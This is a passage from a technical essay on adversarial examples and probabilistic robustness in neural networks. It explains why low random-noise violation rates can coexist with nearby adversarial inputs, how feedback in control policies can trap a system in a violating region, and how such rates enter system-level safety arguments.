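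probability of a violation = Φ(−5) ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻⁷

where Φ(t) is the probability that such a variable is below t. That is about 3 in 10 million. But the typical length of the noise, counting all 784 directions, is

√784 = 28

The border is therefore 5.6 times nearer than a typical noisy image. The noise almost never reaches the border because its length is spread over 784 directions, and only about 1 of the 28 units points towards the border or away from it. Someone trying random noise would need about 16 million draws for a 99% chance of a violation. An adversary who knows the network can compute the gradient of its output, which here gives the direction of the border, and cause a violation with a single step slightly longer than 5 in that direction.

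Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give the general formula. For a flat border, noise with standard deviation σ and a violation probability μ below one half, the distance to the border is

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

The number of inputs n does not appear in this formula, but the typical length of the noise is σ√n, so the same probability of 3 in 10 million means something different for a small controller. With five inputs, as in ACAS Xu, the noise typically has length 2.2, and the border is more than twice that distance away.

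The effect also occurs with the uniform violation rate on a box. Let each of the 784 pixels vary by up to ε in either direction, and suppose the output is the sum of these changes. The sum has a standard deviation of ε√(784/3), or about 16.2ε. If the property limits the sum to five standard deviations, about 81ε, the violation rate is again about 3 in 10 million. But an adversary can raise the sum as high as 784ε, and can violate the property by raising every pixel by slightly more than a tenth of the permitted amount.

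### Research on volume and distance

Early work tested whether the same geometry applies to real networks, whose borders are not flat. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a ReLU network to tell apart points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. The network made no errors on 20 million random points. Yet a gradient search confined to the spheres found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

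Gilmer and colleagues also proved that the average distance to the nearest error on the inner sphere cannot be much more than Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where μ is the error rate on that sphere. For an error rate of one in 10 million, this gives about 0.23. The limit applies to any model, whatever its architecture. It rises only when the error rate falls, and then very slowly.

Another result from the same experiments favours the strict view. A simpler network with squared units, trained on a million points, had an estimated error rate far below one in a billion, but a search could still find errors. When Gilmer and colleagues trained it on unlimited fresh data, it learned a boundary with no errors, so no adversarial search on the spheres could succeed. A sample of any practical size would have given the same result for both versions.

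Ford and colleagues extended the comparison to photographs. In one example, a network mistook 0.21% of the noisy versions of an image for a frog. The typical noise had length 2.22, but a search found an error at a distance of 0.159, about a fourteenth as far. They also applied a classical theorem about Gaussian noise that holds for violation sets of any shape or location. If the violation probability is μ, at least half of all noisy images lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of a violation, and a flat border keeps the violations as far away as the theorem allows. In the 784-pixel example, at least half would be within 5 units of a violation.

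These theorems assume that the data spread out evenly, as on a sphere or in Gaussian noise. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class of images is concentrated in a very small part of the input space. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) found that real image classes are concentrated in this way. The measured volume of a box enclosing all the images of a class shrank at least exponentially as the resolution increased. For data this concentrated, an earlier proof that adversarial examples are inevitable gives no useful bound.

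Attacks nevertheless became easier at higher resolution, in the sense that each colour value had to change less on average. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks on three image collections at four resolutions, including networks with defences. For one of the most robust, trained on seed photographs, the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of images fell from 2.42 × 10⁻⁴ at 64 × 64 pixels to 4.32 × 10⁻⁵ at 400 × 400. This is an average over colour values, and the larger images have 39 times as many, so the total length of the change rose from about 1.7 to 4.6. It remains open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

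Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, treats as separate questions how much of the data lies within a given distance of a failure and whether a particular attack can reach that failure with the information it has. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that no violation is nearby, as is a low violation rate.

### What average-case guarantees cover

Recent work on probabilistic robustness mostly accepts these limits and defends the average-case guarantee only for random disturbances. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents probabilistic robustness as a middle course between ordinary training, which gives accurate but brittle networks, and adversarial training, which trains on deliberately harmful changes and tends to be too conservative. Requiring a correct answer under most disturbances, instead of all, reduces the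 loss of accuracy.

The choice of disturbances can decide the result. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, trained a program to find noise distributions that cause as many errors as possible, and compared them with uniform noise and with a gradient attack. The table gives the share of correctly classified photographs that one network still classified correctly:

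| Largest change per colour value | Uniform noise | Learned noise | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 99.71% | 96.77% | 34.91% |
| 8/255 | 99.30% | 90.98% | 6.33% |
| 16/255 | 97.26% | 76.27% | 0.05% |

At 8/255, the network fails on 0.7% of uniform noise samples and on nearly 94% of attacked images. Both figures are correct, but a developer who reported only the first to someone worried about attackers would mislead them.

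Wang and colleagues prove that robustness under the worst permitted noise distribution lies between the other two measures. This worst-case robustness equals robustness against an adversary if every distribution is permitted, including one that always produces the same harmful change. The learned noise is a useful stress test, though not a proved worst case. Noise that can adapt to each image should do at least as much damage as noise that cannot, but at 16/255 the network's accuracy was 84.17% under adaptive noise and 73.25% under non-adaptive noise, so the search must have missed worse distributions.

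Training against an adversary usually helps with random noise too. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared 229 models and found that adversarial training in most cases improved both kinds of robustness more than methods aimed at random noise did. Those methods did not usually help against an adversary, although they kept higher accuracy on unchanged images. The flat border suggests a reason for this difference. Moving it from a distance of 5 to 6 lowers the violation probability about 290 times, and moving it only 9% further away is enough to lower the probability tenfold. A training method can therefore make random failures much rarer while barely increasing the distance an adversary must move an input.

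An average over many images can also hide how failures are distributed among them. A mean robustness of 99% could mean that every image fails under 1% of disturbances, or that 1% of images fail under all of them. A camera fixed on one scene would recover from the first kind of failure at the next frame, but might never recover from the second. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) argues that existing robustness measures often disagree because each captures only part of the property, and that probabilistic measures can overestimate robustness. It proposes a guarantee about the next unseen input instead.

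### Feedback into the same small cell

A control policy partly chooses its own future inputs, so it can return to a violation again and again without any adversary. Suppose a robot drives along a corridor, and x is its sideways position, from 0 at one wall to 1 at the other. At every step the steering halves its distance from the centre:

next x = 1/2 + (x − 1/2)/2

A separate network sets the speed, and it exceeds the speed limit only when x is between 0.4995 and 0.5005. The violation rate is 0.1% because this interval covers 0.1% of the corridor. But the robot starts at most 1/2 from the centre, and after ten steps it is at most 1/2,048 away. It is then inside the interval, and every decision from then on is a violation.

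If a cell of the same size lay around x = 0.1 instead, the robot could be in it only at the start, because after one step the robot is within 1/4 of the centre and stays there. With a uniformly random starting position, the probability of any violation during the run would be 0.1%. The violation rate is the same in both cases, and only the cell's location relative to the robot's motion differs.

The left-right loops that Amir and colleagues found are a real example. In one simulated scene, the same sensor readings kept producing the same two turns because the policy is deterministic. With one more obstacle 30° to the robot's left, the readings changed just enough for the robot to escape the loop and reach its target.

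To rule out repeated violations of this kind, a developer has to analyse the network together with the motion of the robot. In the corridor, a proof that there are no violations within 1/4 of the centre would be enough. The robot is always there after its first step, so the violation rate in the rest of the corridor would then matter only for that step. A verifier may be able to produce this proof, which covers half the region, even when violations elsewhere make a proof for the whole region impossible.

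### From a rate to a safety argument

Zhao stresses that safety is a property of a whole system, including its backups and human oversight, and that a claim about the network alone can mislead. Even a violation rate of zero shows only that the network meets the stated property. A robot that never drives into an obstacle ahead may still reverse down a staircase if no property covers reversing.

The violating fraction also doesn't measure how severe the violations are. Suppose network A misclassifies 2% of noisy stop signs, always as yield signs, and network B misclassifies 0.5%, always as a speed limit of 50 miles per hour. B has the lower violation rate, but if one in 20 of A's errors and half of B's lead to a crash, A causes a crash at 0.1% of the signs and B at 0.25%.

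Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli (2025), in *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation*, build such differences into the property. An analyst arranges the possible outputs in levels, for example by grouping stop and yield signs as critical signs. The verifier then checks both whether the output can be wrong and whether it can leave the group. A network that confuses only stop and yield signs fails the first check but passes the second, weaker one, and the car could respond to either sign by slowing down and stopping. The levels depend on the analyst's judgement. The method gives verdicts, but a counter could use the same levels to report a separate violation rate for each.

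For a system that meets a dangerous situation only now and then, these facts can be put together as a product:

harm per hour = encounters per hour × probability of a violation per encounter × probability that a violation causes harm

Suppose an aircraft has one relevant encounter in 1,000 flight hours, and the uniform violation rate is 0.1%. If no input is more than five times as likely in reality as under the uniform distribution, the probability that a single decision violates the property is at most 0.5%. If a backup prevents harm in nine out of ten cases, the rate is at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ harmful events per flight hour. But if the network makes 60 decisions in each encounter, the probability of at least one violation could be as high as 30%, and the limit rises to 3 × 10⁻⁵ harmful events per flight hour.

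The violation rate is the easiest of these numbers to obtain. Estimating the factor of five requires flight data, and the factor must hold at every step of the encounter, even after the network's advice has changed the aircraft's course. The backup's success rate must apply to the situations in which the network fails. If both rely on the same faulty sensor, the backup may fail when the network does. This reasoning doesn't apply when an adversary controls the input, because the adversary can choose a violating input however rare it is. In that case, the useful measure is the distance from ordinary inputs to the nearest violation, and a verifier can prove a lower limit on it.

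A large violation rate can also be harmless if the network is rarely exposed to the violating inputs. Suppose two sensors measure the same distance, scaled from 0 to 1, and a network acts unsafely exactly when their readings differ by more than 0.3. If the input region includes every pair of readings, the violation rate is 0.7², or 49%. Working sensors that always agree to within 0.05 never produce a violating input, so the network may run for years without a violation. If one sensor breaks, however, the readings can differ by much more, and this risk is probably why there are two sensors. A check that stops the robot whenever the readings differ by more than 0.3 would remove the danger without changing the network, so the violation rate would still be 49%.
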